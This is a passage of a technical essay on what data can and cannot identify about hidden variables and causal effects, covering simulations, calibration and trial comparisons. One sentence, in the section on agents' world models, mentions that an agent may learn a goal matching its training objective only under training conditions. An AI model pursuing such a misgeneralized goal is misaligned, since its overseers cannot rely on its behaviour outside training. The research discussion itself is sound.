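Failing to identify an effect doesn't mean learning nothing about it. Manski worked out what the records imply when the analyst assumes nothing about why some people got a treatment and others didn't. For a binary treatment and outcome,

$$P(Y_1=1) = P(Y=1,\,T=1) + P(Y_1=1 \mid T=0)\,P(T=0).$$

The records contain everything on the right except $P(Y_1=1 \mid T=0)$, the outcome that untreated people would have had with treatment. This can be anything from 0 to 1, so $P(Y_1=1)$ lies in a range of width $P(T=0)$. By the same argument, $P(Y_0=1)$ lies in a range of width $P(T=1)$. The bounds on the effect, $P(Y_1=1) - P(Y_0=1)$, therefore have width $P(T=0) + P(T=1) = 1$. Before seeing any data the effect could be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the data halve the range, but the bounds always include zero.

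In the invented hospital, 90% of asthmatic patients get intensive care. If all of them got it, their chance of death would be between 5.4% and 15.4%. If all of them got light care, it would be between 2% and 92%. So compared with light care, intensive care could lower their chance of death by as much as 86.6 percentage points or raise it by as much as 13.4. The true effect, a reduction of 14 points, is well inside this range.

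Assumptions narrow the bounds, and an analyst can add them one at a time. If intensive care never kills anyone who would have survived light care, the upper end drops to zero. If it is also true that at most 30% of the patients who got intensive care would have died under light care, the lower end becomes a 23.6-point reduction in the death rate. A reader who doubts the 30% can see how much the conclusion depends on it, which is usually not possible when a fitted model gives only a single number.

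### What identifies a hidden cause or an effect

Causal conclusions require assumptions beyond those needed to infer associations (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025, *Causal Inference*). The confounded Gaussian example shows what we can infer with several kinds of extra information.

**Interventions** work best. If an experimenter sets $X$ at random, with the same variance as before, the slope of $Y$ on $X$ goes to zero. A hundred randomised cases give an interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.2, which is enough to reject the slope of 0.5 found in 10,000 observed cases.

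When nobody can set $X$ directly, an **instrument** can be used instead. This is a variable $Z$ that changes $X$, affects $Y$ only through $X$, and shares no cause with $Y$. If $X = Z + U + e_X$, then $\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Y)/\mathrm{Cov}(Z,X)$ equals the effect $b$, which is zero here. But if $Z$ also adds $0.3Z$ to $Y$ directly, the ratio is 0.3. In the trial that Cooper and colleagues proposed for the pneumonia models, the randomised advice could serve as an instrument for hospital admission if it affected survival only through admission.

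**Several environments** help if the analyst knows what differs between them. Suppose that at a second site $e_X$ has variance 2 and everything else is the same. The variance of $X$ rises from 2 to 3. In the model $Y = bX + cU + \text{noise}$, the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ should rise by $b$. It stays at 1, so $b = 0$. Now suppose instead that only the variance of $U$ differs at the second site, where it is 2. The variance of $X$ again rises to 3, but the covariance rises to 2. An analyst who still believes that only $e_X$ changed will conclude that $b = 1$, and this wrong model fits both sites exactly. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) derives a similar limit for health records from several sites. The records reflect both a patient's physiology and the process of care, and they need not determine how the true physiological state relates to the outcome at each site.

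**Known noise** can also narrow the possible effects. If the analyst knows that both errors have variance 1, then $1 + 2b - 2b^2 = 1$, so the effect $b$ is either 0 or 1. Knowing that $U$ pushes $X$ and $Y$ in the same direction rules out 1.

When there is no confounder, the shape of the noise can show which of two variables causes the other. Let $X$ and $e$ be independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, with $Y = X + e$. When $Y$ is 1, $X$ can be anything from 0 to 1, but when $Y$ is 2, $X$ must be 1. A model in which $Y$ causes $X$ can't reproduce this pattern by adding noise that is independent of $Y$. If $X$ and $e$ are normal instead, the spread of $X$ is the same at every value of $Y$, and both directions fit.

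### Hidden variables behind images and recordings

The same problem arises when researchers use a neural network to recover hidden variables from raw data. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the recordings $x$ are a mixture $f(s)$ of independent hidden sources $s$, such as several voices picked up by several microphones. If the mixing is linear, there are as many recordings as sources, and at most one source is normally distributed, the recordings identify the sources up to order and scale. If two sources are normal, the method cannot separate them, because rotating a pair of independent standard normals gives another such pair.

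For nonlinear mixing, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that independence alone isn't enough to recover the sources. In their construction for two recordings, $z_1$ is the percentile of $x_1$ in its own distribution, and $z_2$ is the percentile of $x_2$ among cases with the same $x_1$. Then $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and together determine both recordings, so they meet ICA's requirements for a solution. But $z_1$ is only a rescaled version of the first recording, with both voices still mixed in it. A flexible network trained to find independent factors could return this answer and fit the data perfectly.

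Later positive results use extra information or restrict the mixing. In 2020, Ilyes Khemakhem, Diederik Kingma and colleagues proved identifiability for a model in which the analyst records an auxiliary variable, such as a time period or a class label. The sources must be independent given this variable, and their distributions must change with it in sufficiently varied ways. If each of $n$ sources is normal with a changing mean and variance, the theorem requires at least $2n + 1$ suitable values of the auxiliary variable, or 21 for ten sources. The mixing must also lose no information. In 2022, Bohdan Kivva and colleagues proved a result that doesn't need the auxiliary variable. They showed that if the hidden variables follow a mixture of normal distributions and the mixing function is piecewise linear, the variables can be recovered up to a linear transformation and a shift. Each recovered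 coordinate may therefore be a blend of the original variables rather than a single real factor.

These theorems describe the best fit with unlimited data, which a trained network may not reach. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks recover the processes behind their data in practice.

### Agents that cope with many changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must know to make good decisions however its environment changes. They prove that if an agent is optimal under a large enough set of changes, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that influence its utility, including variables the agent never observes.

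The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent switches its decision. In the two coin models above, suppose an agent bets on $Y$, winning 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. We tell it that with probability $p$ somebody will set $X = 1$, and that otherwise somebody will set $Y = 0$. If setting $X = 1$ makes $Y = 1$ with probability $q$, the chance that $Y = 1$ is $pq$, and an optimal agent switches its bet when $pq = 1/2$. If it switches at $p = 2/3$, then $q = 3/4$, so the treatment works. If the treatment does nothing, $q = 1/2$ and the agent is indifferent only at $p = 1$. The agent's bets therefore distinguish two models that observational data cannot, however much we collect. The full proof repeats this kind of query with many mixtures of interventions.

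The theorem has strong assumptions:

- the agent performs well under all mixtures of local interventions, meaning changes to a variable that do not depend on other variables, and these include changes to hidden variables;
- the agent's input includes which change has occurred;
- the utility function is known, and the best decision depends on the state of the environment;
- the agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine its utility;
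- each variable has finitely many values, and the environment is not one of a measure-zero set of exceptions.

If the agent is only nearly optimal, its choices determine an approximate model, and weak causal links may be impossible to recover. When the agent's performance falls only slightly short of optimal, the model's errors grow in proportion to the shortfall.

Richens and Everitt's result is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the robust agent's behaviour already contains information about interventions. They stress that training cannot produce such an agent if the training data do not identify the causal model. Their result therefore gives no reason to trust a model that has only predicted held-out records well. It would apply if the model had also handled a wide range of interventions, a condition close to Steinhardt's criterion for a good latent variable.

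Several later papers relax the assumptions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the theorem to agents whose actions affect their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals instead. If an agent achieves every goal of up to $n$ steps with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability, its choices determine each transition probability $P$ of the environment to within

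$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 51$, the error is at most about 0.11. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes may not have learned anything about these probabilities. Even the long-range agent may not have learned whether one part of the current state causes another, because the transition probabilities are usually compatible with causation in either direction.

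That theorem requires the agent to observe the whole state of its environment. Two papers examine what happens when it can't. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that the agent's choices still determine the transition probabilities if its goals refer to the true hidden states. If the goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent performs well on average. With full observation, this is enough to recover the approximate effects of actions, but not counterfactuals. With partial observation, different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour on every goal up to a given length. The agent must then remember whatever helps predict future observations, which need not match the hidden state.

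So these theorems guarantee knowledge of a hidden variable only when success depends on that variable and observations can't substitute for it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, add that Richens and Everitt take the agent's utility function as given. But an agent may have learned a goal that matches the training objective only under training conditions.

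### Would a larger model class solve the problem?

A commenter on Steinhardt's post expected a capable learner to replace the straight line with a quadratic. This expectation relies on the line visibly failing to fit the data. In the Gaussian example, the analyst's first model already appears to be well specified, so the learner would keep that model.

Suppose the learner is more thorough and considers every value of $b$ along with the hidden variable $U$. The true process is now among its hypotheses. For any two hypotheses $M_1$ and $M_2$ that give the same distribution of observables, Bayes' rule gives

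$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid D)}{P(M_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid M_1)}{P(D \mid M_2)} \times \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)} = \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}.$$

The likelihoods are equal for every possible dataset, so the posterior odds always equal the prior odds. A preference for simplicity can shift the odds towards the wrong model. That model has three parameters for the variances and covariance, while the true one, with no effect and a hidden cause, has four. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which applies a standard penalty for extra parameters, therefore favours the wrong model by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which is 100 for 10,000 cases.

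Enlarging the class helps the learner represent its uncertainty. If its prior is spread over many values of $b$, its posterior for the effect will remain wide however much data it gets, instead of narrowing around 0.5. But larger classes also tend to contain more equivalent models. Yacoby (2023) argues in *But What Did You Actually Learn?* that as deep latent variable models become more complex, it becomes more likely that several explain the data equally well.

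Plentiful data may still not be rich enough to identify the latent variables, as another commenter on the post pointed out. The commenter thought this could happen only in a misspecified model, but the same problem arises in a model class that contains the true Gaussian process.

Medical knowledge that asthma is dangerous, a comparison of many hospitals, or an experiment could settle the question. The best argument for the capable learner is that it would have such better priors and data, but a learner with a small model class could use them too. In the Gaussian example, a straight line fitted to a hundred randomised cases gets closer to the true effect than the most flexible learner is guaranteed to get with a million observed cases.

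## Simulations in which the hidden values are known

In a simulation, a researcher writes down the true process, generates data from it, fits a slightly wrong model, and compares the inferred hidden values with the real ones. The researcher can also fit the right model to the same data to check whether an error comes from the model or from too little data. Researchers can therefore use simulations to prove that a failure happens and see how, but not to measure how often it happens in practice, because they chose both the true process and the wrong model, sometimes to produce a failure.

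### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, studied an imaginary machine that turns effort $x$ into work $y$. Without friction it would produce $y = \beta x$, where $\beta$ is its efficiency. With friction, it produces

$$y = \frac{0.65\,x}{1 + 0.05\,x}$$

plus measurement error. The true efficiency is 0.65, the slope of this curve at $x = 0$, where friction costs nothing. The analyst ignores friction and fits a straight line through the origin.

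In O'Hagan's *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (2015), the estimated efficiency from 11 measurements spread between $x = 0.1$ and $x = 4$ is 0.562, with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91 measurements, it is 0.571, with a standard deviation of 0.012, so the true value is more than six standard deviations from the estimate. Unlimited data would give 0.565.

Over this range the best line stays within 0.1 of the true curve, while the standard deviations in O'Hagan's results imply measurement errors of about 0.25, so the line doesn't look wrong. As he remarks, it takes a lot of data to see any curvature.

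The estimate converges to 0.565 because the least-squares slope, $E[xy]/E[x^2]$, is an average of $y/x$ weighted by $x^2$. Large efforts therefore count most, and the ratio falls from 0.65 near zero to 0.54 at $x = 4$. As with the line through the parabola, the answer depends on where the analyst collects the data. Unlimited data between 0.1 and 2 would give 0.605, and unlimited data between 2 and 6 would give 0.529. Neither estimate is right, though an analyst who tried both ranges could tell from the disagreement that the model was wrong.

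O'Hagan's second example has two hidden parameters. An object heats up in a hot medium that is cooling. The model for its temperature is $\theta_1 t e^{-\theta_2 t}$, where $\theta_1$ is the initial heating rate and $\theta_2$ controls the cooling. The true values are 10 and 0.413, and the true peak temperature is 12.2. Fitting the model to 91 early measurements gives a heating rate of 10.6, which is close, but a peak of 19.4. Fitting it to 91 measurements over a longer period gives a cooling parameter of 0.401 and a peak of 11.9, both close, but a heating rate of 12.8 with a standard deviation of only 0.19. So the same data can give a good estimate of one hidden quantity and a bad estimate of another.

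### A term for what the model leaves out

In 2001, Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed adding a **discrepancy term** to such models. For the machine, this gives

$$y = \beta x + \delta(x) + \text{error},$$

where $\delta$ is an unknown smooth function. Their prior for $\delta$ is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves, with an average of zero everywhere. The approach is still standard. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends a discrepancy term as a way to prevent biased parameter estimates, provided that the modeller chooses the priors carefully.

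The simple machine shows why that proviso matters. With a vague prior on $\delta$, the posterior for the efficiency is much wider and no longer narrows steadily as data are added, but it still misses the true value of 0.65. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (Li and Xiong, 2022) quotes an estimate of 0.533 from 61 measurements, which is further from the true value than the limit of the plain line's estimate.

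The reason is non-identification, meaning that for any value of $\beta$, some $\delta$ makes the sum match the true curve perfectly. The data therefore determine the sum but not how to divide it. The division depends on the prior, and a prior that averages zero favours efficiencies that let $\delta$ stay small. At the true efficiency, $\delta$ has to fall to −0.43 at $x = 4$, whereas at an efficiency of 0.565 it never has to exceed 0.1 in size. Including $\delta$ does improve predictions inside the tested range, and more data improve them further, but more data don't help at $x = 6$, which is outside the range.

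Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then gave the prior some facts about friction. The discrepancy is zero at zero effort, it starts out flat, and it is falling at $x = 0.5$ and $x = 1.5$. This brought the estimate to 0.638. Li and Xiong object that such precise conditions on a curve's slope are hard to come by. Their own method instead makes the analyst fix the average discrepancy over some range of $x$. This identifies the efficiency, but each choice identifies a different value:

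| Assumption about the discrepancy | Estimated efficiency (truth: 0.65) |
|---|---|
| There is none (unlimited data) | 0.566 |
| Smooth, with prior average zero | 0.533 |
| Zero and flat at $x=0$, then falling | 0.638 |
| Averages zero from 0.2 to 4 | 0.574 |
| Averages zero from 0.2 to 1 | 0.629 |
| Averages its true value, −0.16, from 0.2 to 4 | 0.650 |

Only the last assumption gives exactly the right answer, but an analyst would need to know the size of the friction losses to make it. The assumption about low efforts is more realistic, since an engineer may well know that friction matters little there. Nuclear TALENT's *Introduction to discrepancy models*, a chapter for physicists, recommends building the prior from this kind of rough knowledge about where a theory is more reliable.

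Discrepancy terms can work well when the physics supplies a good prior. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) describes blood-pressure data simulated from a model with one more resistance than the fitted model. As the extra resistance increased, the fitted model's estimate of the main resistance moved further from the true value. With a discrepancy term, the posterior covered the true value in every case.

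### A heart-cell model that passed its validation test

Researchers use models of heart cells to predict whether a drug will disturb the heartbeat. In *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model*, Lei, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) took one published model of a human heart cell as the truth and fitted another to its output. The second model is a modification of the first, with the same electrical currents, but five of them respond somewhat differently to voltage. The hidden values were eight conductances, each of which sets the maximum strength of one current.

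The simulated data were voltage recordings of five beats at one beat per second, with small random errors. Lei and colleagues first fitted the true model to these data. This fit recovered all the conductances accurately, so the recordings contained enough information to estimate them. Lei and colleagues then fitted the wrong model and tested it in two new situations.

- At one beat per second, the fit was excellent.
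- At two beats per second, which modellers commonly use as a validation test, the predictions were very accurate.
- With 75% of one potassium current blocked, as a drug might do, the true cell took slightly longer to return to its resting voltage after each beat. The fitted model predicted that it would not return at all.

None of the inferred conductances was close to its true value, and two were at the lowest value the prior allowed. The posterior was nevertheless very narrow. Lei and colleagues drew 200 sets of parameters from it, and the resulting predictions for the blocked current were so similar that they looked like a single line. The test at two beats per second did not reveal the problem because it was too similar to the original data. The difference between two published models of the same cell is also a fairly mild misspecification, because a model of a real cell may lack whole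 currents.

Lei and colleagues also tried accepting any parameters that fitted the recordings reasonably well, instead of only the best. They found 1,079 such sets, whose predictions for the blocked current varied widely and included the true value. Only 70 of the sets predicted it well, and the original recordings did not show which ones.

In a separate simulation, they tested discrepancy terms on models of a single potassium channel. They generated currents from one model, fitted two simpler models, A and B, to the currents under a wave-shaped voltage, and predicted the current under two new voltage patterns. The table gives model A's typical error in picoamperes, of which measurement noise alone accounts for 25.

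| Discrepancy in model A | Fitted data | New staircase pattern | New heartbeat pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 39.4 | 68.1 | 59.6 |
| A function of time | 25.7 | 109.4 | 90.4 |
| A function of voltage and how many channels are open | 29.3 | 76.6 | 61.3 |
| Errors correlated over time | 45.0 | 104.9 | 85.7 |

The time-dependent term fitted the data almost to within the noise but gave the worst predictions, because it repeated the errors of the old experiment in the new one. For model A, the term that depends on voltage and open channels captured a decaying current that the model alone got wrong, but the overall error was still slightly higher than with no term. For model B, the same term gave the best predictions, but it was unclear how much of the current to attribute to the channel and how much to the discrepancy. The choice of term also changed the inferred channel parameters considerably.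 Lei and colleagues recommend that modellers run similar simulations on their own models, with data from several model structures.

### Better held-out likelihood, worse parameters

The model with correlated errors made poor central predictions for model A, but its predictions were spread widely enough that it consistently got the best log-likelihood. Researchers often use the average log-likelihood of held-out data to choose between models, or between approximations to a posterior, such as those from variational Bayes. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) constructs examples in which this measure leads to the wrong choice.

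In the first simulation, the true slope of $y$ on $x$ is 1, and the scatter around the line is larger than the model assumes. The exact posterior from 100 points gives a 95% interval for the slope of 0.63 to 1.07. Deshpande and colleagues then widened an accurate approximation of this posterior step by step. Its score on held-out data kept improving, because the extra uncertainty about the slope made up for the missing scatter in $y$. The approximation with the best score gave an interval of −0.29 to 1.99, which includes zero, so an analyst who used it could not have concluded that $x$ and $y$ are related.

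The second example fits a straight line to 500 points from the curve $y = -2x - 1 + x^2$ with added noise, using a real approximation method run with five different settings. The setting with the best held-out score gave a slope interval of −4.46 to 0.74, while the exact interval was −1.96 to −1.79.

These examples show that the score is a poor guide to how close an approximation is to the exact posterior, which can itself be far from the truth. In the second example, $x$ follows a standard normal distribution, so the best line has a slope of −2. The wide interval contains this value, but the exact one does not. The exact posterior is too narrow here because the model understates the scatter around the line, a problem that the sandwich variance addresses. The score can also rank an approximation above the exact posterior when the model is correctly specified. This happened for some widened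 approximations with ten data points, though it should disappear as the data grow.

Another of their examples compares fitted models with the truth, using 100,000 points scattered around the line $y = x$. One model has the right line but the wrong shape of noise, while the other has the right shape of noise but fixes the line's intercept at 0.45 instead of 0. On 395,000 held-out points, the model with the wrong line had the better log-likelihood, −1.389 against −1.420, because getting the noise right improved the likelihood more than getting the line wrong reduced it. Its typical prediction error was larger, 1.025 against 1.000. An analyst who chose the model with the better likelihood in order to learn the line would have gotten the wrong line.

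### Counting clusters

Biologists often fit mixture models, like the one with hidden classes of pneumonia patients, to find out how many types of cell or how many populations are in a dataset. Each of the $k$ groups has a distribution of some standard shape, and the analyst reads the number of groups from the posterior for $k$. If the shape is exactly right, this posterior converges to the true number. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved that if the shape is even slightly wrong, then for every fixed $k$

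$$P(k \mid x_1, \dots, x_N) \to 0 \quad\text{as } N \to \infty.$$

The theorem applies when no finite number of the model's shapes reproduces the true distribution exactly, but enough of them can approximate it arbitrarily closely. The prior must give some probability to those close approximations, and the shapes must meet some regularity conditions, which normal distributions do.

The proof has two steps. First, the posterior converges to the true distribution of the data because close approximations exist. Second, for any $k$, mixtures of at most $k$ groups stay at least a fixed distance from that distribution, so their posterior probability goes to zero. Suppose there is really one group, with a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. The model first describes it with one normal distribution, then with two of different widths, and then with more as the data reveal finer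 detail. The KL divergence from the truth goes to zero, unlike that of the line fitted to a parabola, so the predictions of the observables become perfect even as the number of groups gets further from the truth.

Cai and colleagues ran simulations with up to 10,000 points. When the data came from one or two normal groups, the posterior settled on the right number of groups. The number kept growing when the groups had the sharper Laplace shape, and also when 1% of the points came from a Laplace distribution and the rest from two normal groups. Setting a maximum for $k$ doesn't solve the problem, since the posterior then typically settles on the maximum. Cai (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference When the Model Is Wrong*, reports that some Bayesian methods designed to tolerate wrong models also give increasingly wrong counts.

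The theorem concerns unlimited data, so the count from a particular dataset may still be useful. Cai and colleagues tested this on two real datasets with a reference number of groups. One contained gene activity in 3,008 mouse brain cells and the other in 203 samples of human lung tissue. In both, the model's count matched the reference number on a small subset of the data and rose as they added the rest. An analyst without a reference number can also fit the model to subsets of increasing size. If the count rises, it probably reflects the amount of data as well as the number of real groups.

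## Observational estimates compared with randomised trials

Randomised trials can test observational methods against real effects, rather than effects a researcher has chosen for a simulation. Random assignment identifies the average causal effect without a model of who gets the treatment. The analyst sets the trial's control group aside, estimates the same effect from non-randomised data, and compares the two estimates. The difference reflects both the method's error and the sampling error in each estimate. Economists have tested structural models against experiments in a similar way.

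### A job-training experiment

The best-known comparison concerns the National Supported Work Demonstration, an American programme of the mid-1970s. At ten sites it offered 9 to 18 months of paid, supervised work to people with poor job prospects: women on long-term welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and high-school dropouts. The programme assigned places to qualified applicants at random. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, compared participants with controls after the programme ended. In 1982 dollars, the women in the programme earned $851 a year more than their controls, and the men $886 more. The men's figure is imprecise, with a standard error of $476 and a 95% interval from about −$50 to $1,820.

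LaLonde then put the controls aside and did what an economist without an experiment would have done. He drew comparison groups from two national datasets, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS) matched to Social Security records, and applied the standard methods of the time. For men, the two largest comparison groups gave these estimates of the programme's effect on yearly earnings:

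| Method | Trial's own controls | PSID men | CPS men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in 1978 earnings | $886 | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| Same, adjusted for age, schooling and race | $798 | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
| Difference in earnings growth, 1975–78 | $847 | $425 | $1,714 |
| Same, adjusted for age | $856 | −$749 | $195 |
| Adjusted for 1975 earnings, age, schooling and race | $802 | −$2,119 | −$1,102 |
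| Adjusted for everything recorded | $662 | −$1,228 | −$805 |

The choice of method has little effect on the estimate when participants are compared with the trial's controls, but a very large effect when they are compared with men from the PSID survey. With the survey men, adjusting for every recorded variable would have led an economist to report that the programme lowered earnings. The two groups were very different to begin with, as participants earned about $3,000 on average in 1975 and the survey men about $19,000.

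For women, the errors mostly went the other way. After LaLonde adjusted for everything recorded, including whether a woman had been on welfare, his estimates from four comparison groups ranged from $1,041 to $2,146. He also tried a method by the economist James Heckman that allows for unrecorded reasons for joining the programme. It usually assumes that the unrecorded influences on joining and on earnings follow a joint normal distribution. This method brought the men's estimates closer to the trial's, but they still ranged from −$1,333 to $213.

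### Would goodness of fit have picked the right estimate?

An economist would not have taken all these estimates seriously, because a method can be tested on earnings from before the training began. If it properly accounts for the differences between two groups, it should find no difference in those earnings. LaLonde applied this test, and it rules out some very bad estimates. After adjustment for age, schooling and race, the participating men had already earned $7,624 less than the PSID men in 1975, so nobody should have believed that the programme reduced their 1978 earnings by $8,067.

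But the test also rejects good estimates and accepts bad ones. One estimate for women was $870, only $19 from the trial's estimate, but it fails the test because the groups' adjusted earnings before training differed by $1,550. Another comparison group was 118 women in the PSID who had received welfare in 1975 and were out of work when surveyed in 1976. Before the training, they earned almost the same as the participants, and LaLonde judged their other characteristics nearly the same too, although they were about seven years older. The estimates from this group pass the test and barely change between methods, but they are roughly 3.5 times the true effect, or about $2,100 too high.

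The reason is easy to see in symbols. Let $T=1$ for participants, let $X$ be the recorded characteristics, and let $Y_0$ be what a person would earn without the programme. An analyst who compares participants with non-participants who have the same $X$ will, with enough data, get the true average effect on participants plus an error of

$$E[Y_0 \mid T=1] \;-\; E\big\{E[Y \mid T=0, X] \,\big|\, T=1\big\}.$$

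The first term is what the participants would have earned without the programme, and the second is what similar non-participants earned. A regression that fits the non-participants better improves the estimate of the second term, but the first is a counterfactual that only the trial's controls reveal. In 1979 the control women earned $3,819 on average, and the 118 welfare recipients from the PSID earned $1,602. The groups had looked alike in 1975, but an unrecorded difference, perhaps that the controls had all applied for a job programme, led to very different earnings later.

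The error is zero if, among people with the same $X$, those who joined and those who didn't would have had the same average earnings without the programme. Economists call a slightly stronger version of this assumption **unconfoundedness**. In 1989 Heckman and Joseph Hotz answered LaLonde by arguing that specification tests could rule out the worst estimators. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, agree, but note that the tests gave no clear way to choose among the many estimators that fit reasonably well and rely on different identifying assumptions. The causal hierarchy theorem gives reason to expect this difficulty.

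### Matching participants with similar people

Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a more optimistic conclusion in 1999. They used the **propensity score**, $P(T=1 \mid X)$, which is the probability that a person with characteristics $X$ is in the programme. They compared participants with survey men who had similar scores and discarded survey men who resembled no participant. They also kept only the men in the trial whose 1974 earnings were known, which left 185 participants and 260 controls. Their matched estimates came close to the trial's estimate of $1,794 for this subsample.

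Smith and Todd reanalysed the same programme in *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?* and found that the matched estimates depended heavily on which variables went into the propensity score and which men were in the sample. Dehejia (2005) replied in *Practical propensity score matching* that each combination of treatment and comparison group needs its own specification of the score. This is a fair defence of the method, but it means that an analyst who has no trial must make more choices without a benchmark to guide them.

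Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with ten estimators, including machine-learning methods and doubly robust estimators, which combine two models and need only one of them to be correct. With the CPS men as the comparison group, every adjusted estimate was positive and several were close to the trial's $1,794. With the PSID men, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. Imbens and Xu then trimmed both samples to people with close counterparts in the other group, which brought the estimates much closer to one another. In the trimmed CPS sample, they also agreed with the trial. In the trimmed PSID sample, they were all negative, while the trial's estimate for the same participants was $306, but the standard errors are too large for a firm conclusion. In LaLonde's original sample of men, the estimates from the modern methods again mostly agreed with one another but not with the trial.

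Better methods therefore solved one of the problems LaLonde identified, that estimates depended on arbitrary modelling choices. But even when several methods give similar estimates, they may be estimating only the adjusted difference between two groups, which may not equal the causal effect.

To check whether the CPS sample's agreement with the trial was more than luck, Imbens and Xu ran **placebo tests**, which estimate an effect that must be zero. They estimated the effect of the training on earnings in 1975, before it began. The trial data gave estimates near zero. With either set of survey men as the comparison group, every estimator found a large negative effect, even after trimming. The tests are not conclusive, because they cannot adjust for 1975 earnings as the main analysis does. A failure might only mean that 1975 earnings are an important confounder. But it might also mean that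 something unrecorded, such as perseverance, affects both joining the training and earnings, and an analyst without the trial could not tell which.

Imbens and Xu's estimates of the effect for each participant's combination of characteristics are another reason to suspect that the near match in averages was luck. These estimates ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the trial data, but from −$5,667 to $7,102 in the untrimmed CPS comparison, where more than a quarter were negative. Imbens and Xu conclude that Dehejia and Wahba's subsample combined with the CPS is an outlier in how well it recovers the trial's results. Methodologists have used this version of the data most, which may have given them too much confidence.

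### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Between 1982 and 1992, prescriptions for hormone therapy after menopause rose from 13.6 million to 31.7 million a year in the United States, partly because doctors thought it protected the heart. The evidence came from cohort studies, which follow people who have chosen their own treatments. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 meta-analysis of these studies, which estimated that users of combined oestrogen and progestin had 0.66 times the risk of coronary heart disease of non-users (interval 0.53 to 0.84). In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of the combined therapy against a placebo in more than 16,000 women, reported a hazard ratio of 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63). A hazard ratio compares the rates at which an event occurs in two groups, so the therapy appeared to raise the risk by 29%.

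Much of the disagreement between the cohort studies and the randomised trials of hormones came from when the cohort studies began follow-up. *Point: Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* explains that these studies compared women who were already taking hormones with women who had never taken them or had stopped. The trials found that the extra risk came in the first years of use, which most of the current users in the cohorts had already passed through. Confounding had been the obvious explanation, since women who chose hormones might have been healthier or richer.

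Suppose that 4 in every 1,000 non-users have a heart attack each year. Among users, the figure is 6 in each of the first two years and 3 a year after that. A trial that follows women for five years from their first pill will count 21 heart attacks per 1,000 users and 20 per 1,000 non-users, a ratio of 1.05. A cohort study that enrols women two years into treatment will find a ratio of 0.75. Both ratios are correct, but only the trial's is useful to a woman deciding whether to start, because it includes the first two years of treatment.

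Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, returned to the Nurses' Health Study, one of the cohorts that had suggested a benefit. They treated its records as a sequence of small trials. In each one they sorted the eligible women into those who started the combined therapy and those who did not, and compared the two groups from then on, whether or not the women kept to their choice. The results were:

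- a hazard ratio of 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) for the first two years;
- 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) for the whole follow-up;
- 0.84 (0.61 to 1.14) for women within ten years of menopause, and 1.12 (0.84 to 1.48) for the rest.

The apparent protection of about a third disappeared. Hernán and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the trial's shorter follow-up and to differences in the women's time since menopause. Researchers had also run a cohort study alongside the Women's Health Initiative trial. *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* (2005) reports that the cohort study's results became rather similar to the trial's after control for confounding and time since starting the therapy, though some difference remained for stroke.

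These re-analyses are good evidence that the original studies addressed the wrong question, but weaker evidence that an observational study alone would have produced the right answer, because the researchers already knew the trial's result. The intervals are also wide enough to allow for some confounding. The discrepancy persists in the literature. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy*, covering articles from 2000 to 2019, found that observational studies still showed fewer heart attacks among users, with a relative risk of 0.79. The trials it covered had enrolled older women with more existing illness.

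Even a randomised trial can mislead about the timing of an effect, because random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start but not necessarily years later. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* describes an earlier trial of women who already had heart disease, in which the hazard ratio was 1.52 in the first year and 0.67 in years four and five. The later figure could reflect a delayed benefit, but it could also arise if the therapy harmed the most vulnerable women early. The remaining users would then be less vulnerable than the remaining non-users, and their risk would be lower even if the therapy no longer had any effect.

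### Drug trials emulated from insurance claims

Hernán and James Robins turned this approach into a general method. In *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* (2016), they recommend treating an observational analysis as an attempt to imitate the randomised trial that would answer the question. The analyst writes down who would be eligible, what the treatments are and when follow-up begins, then looks for the nearest equivalent of each in the records.

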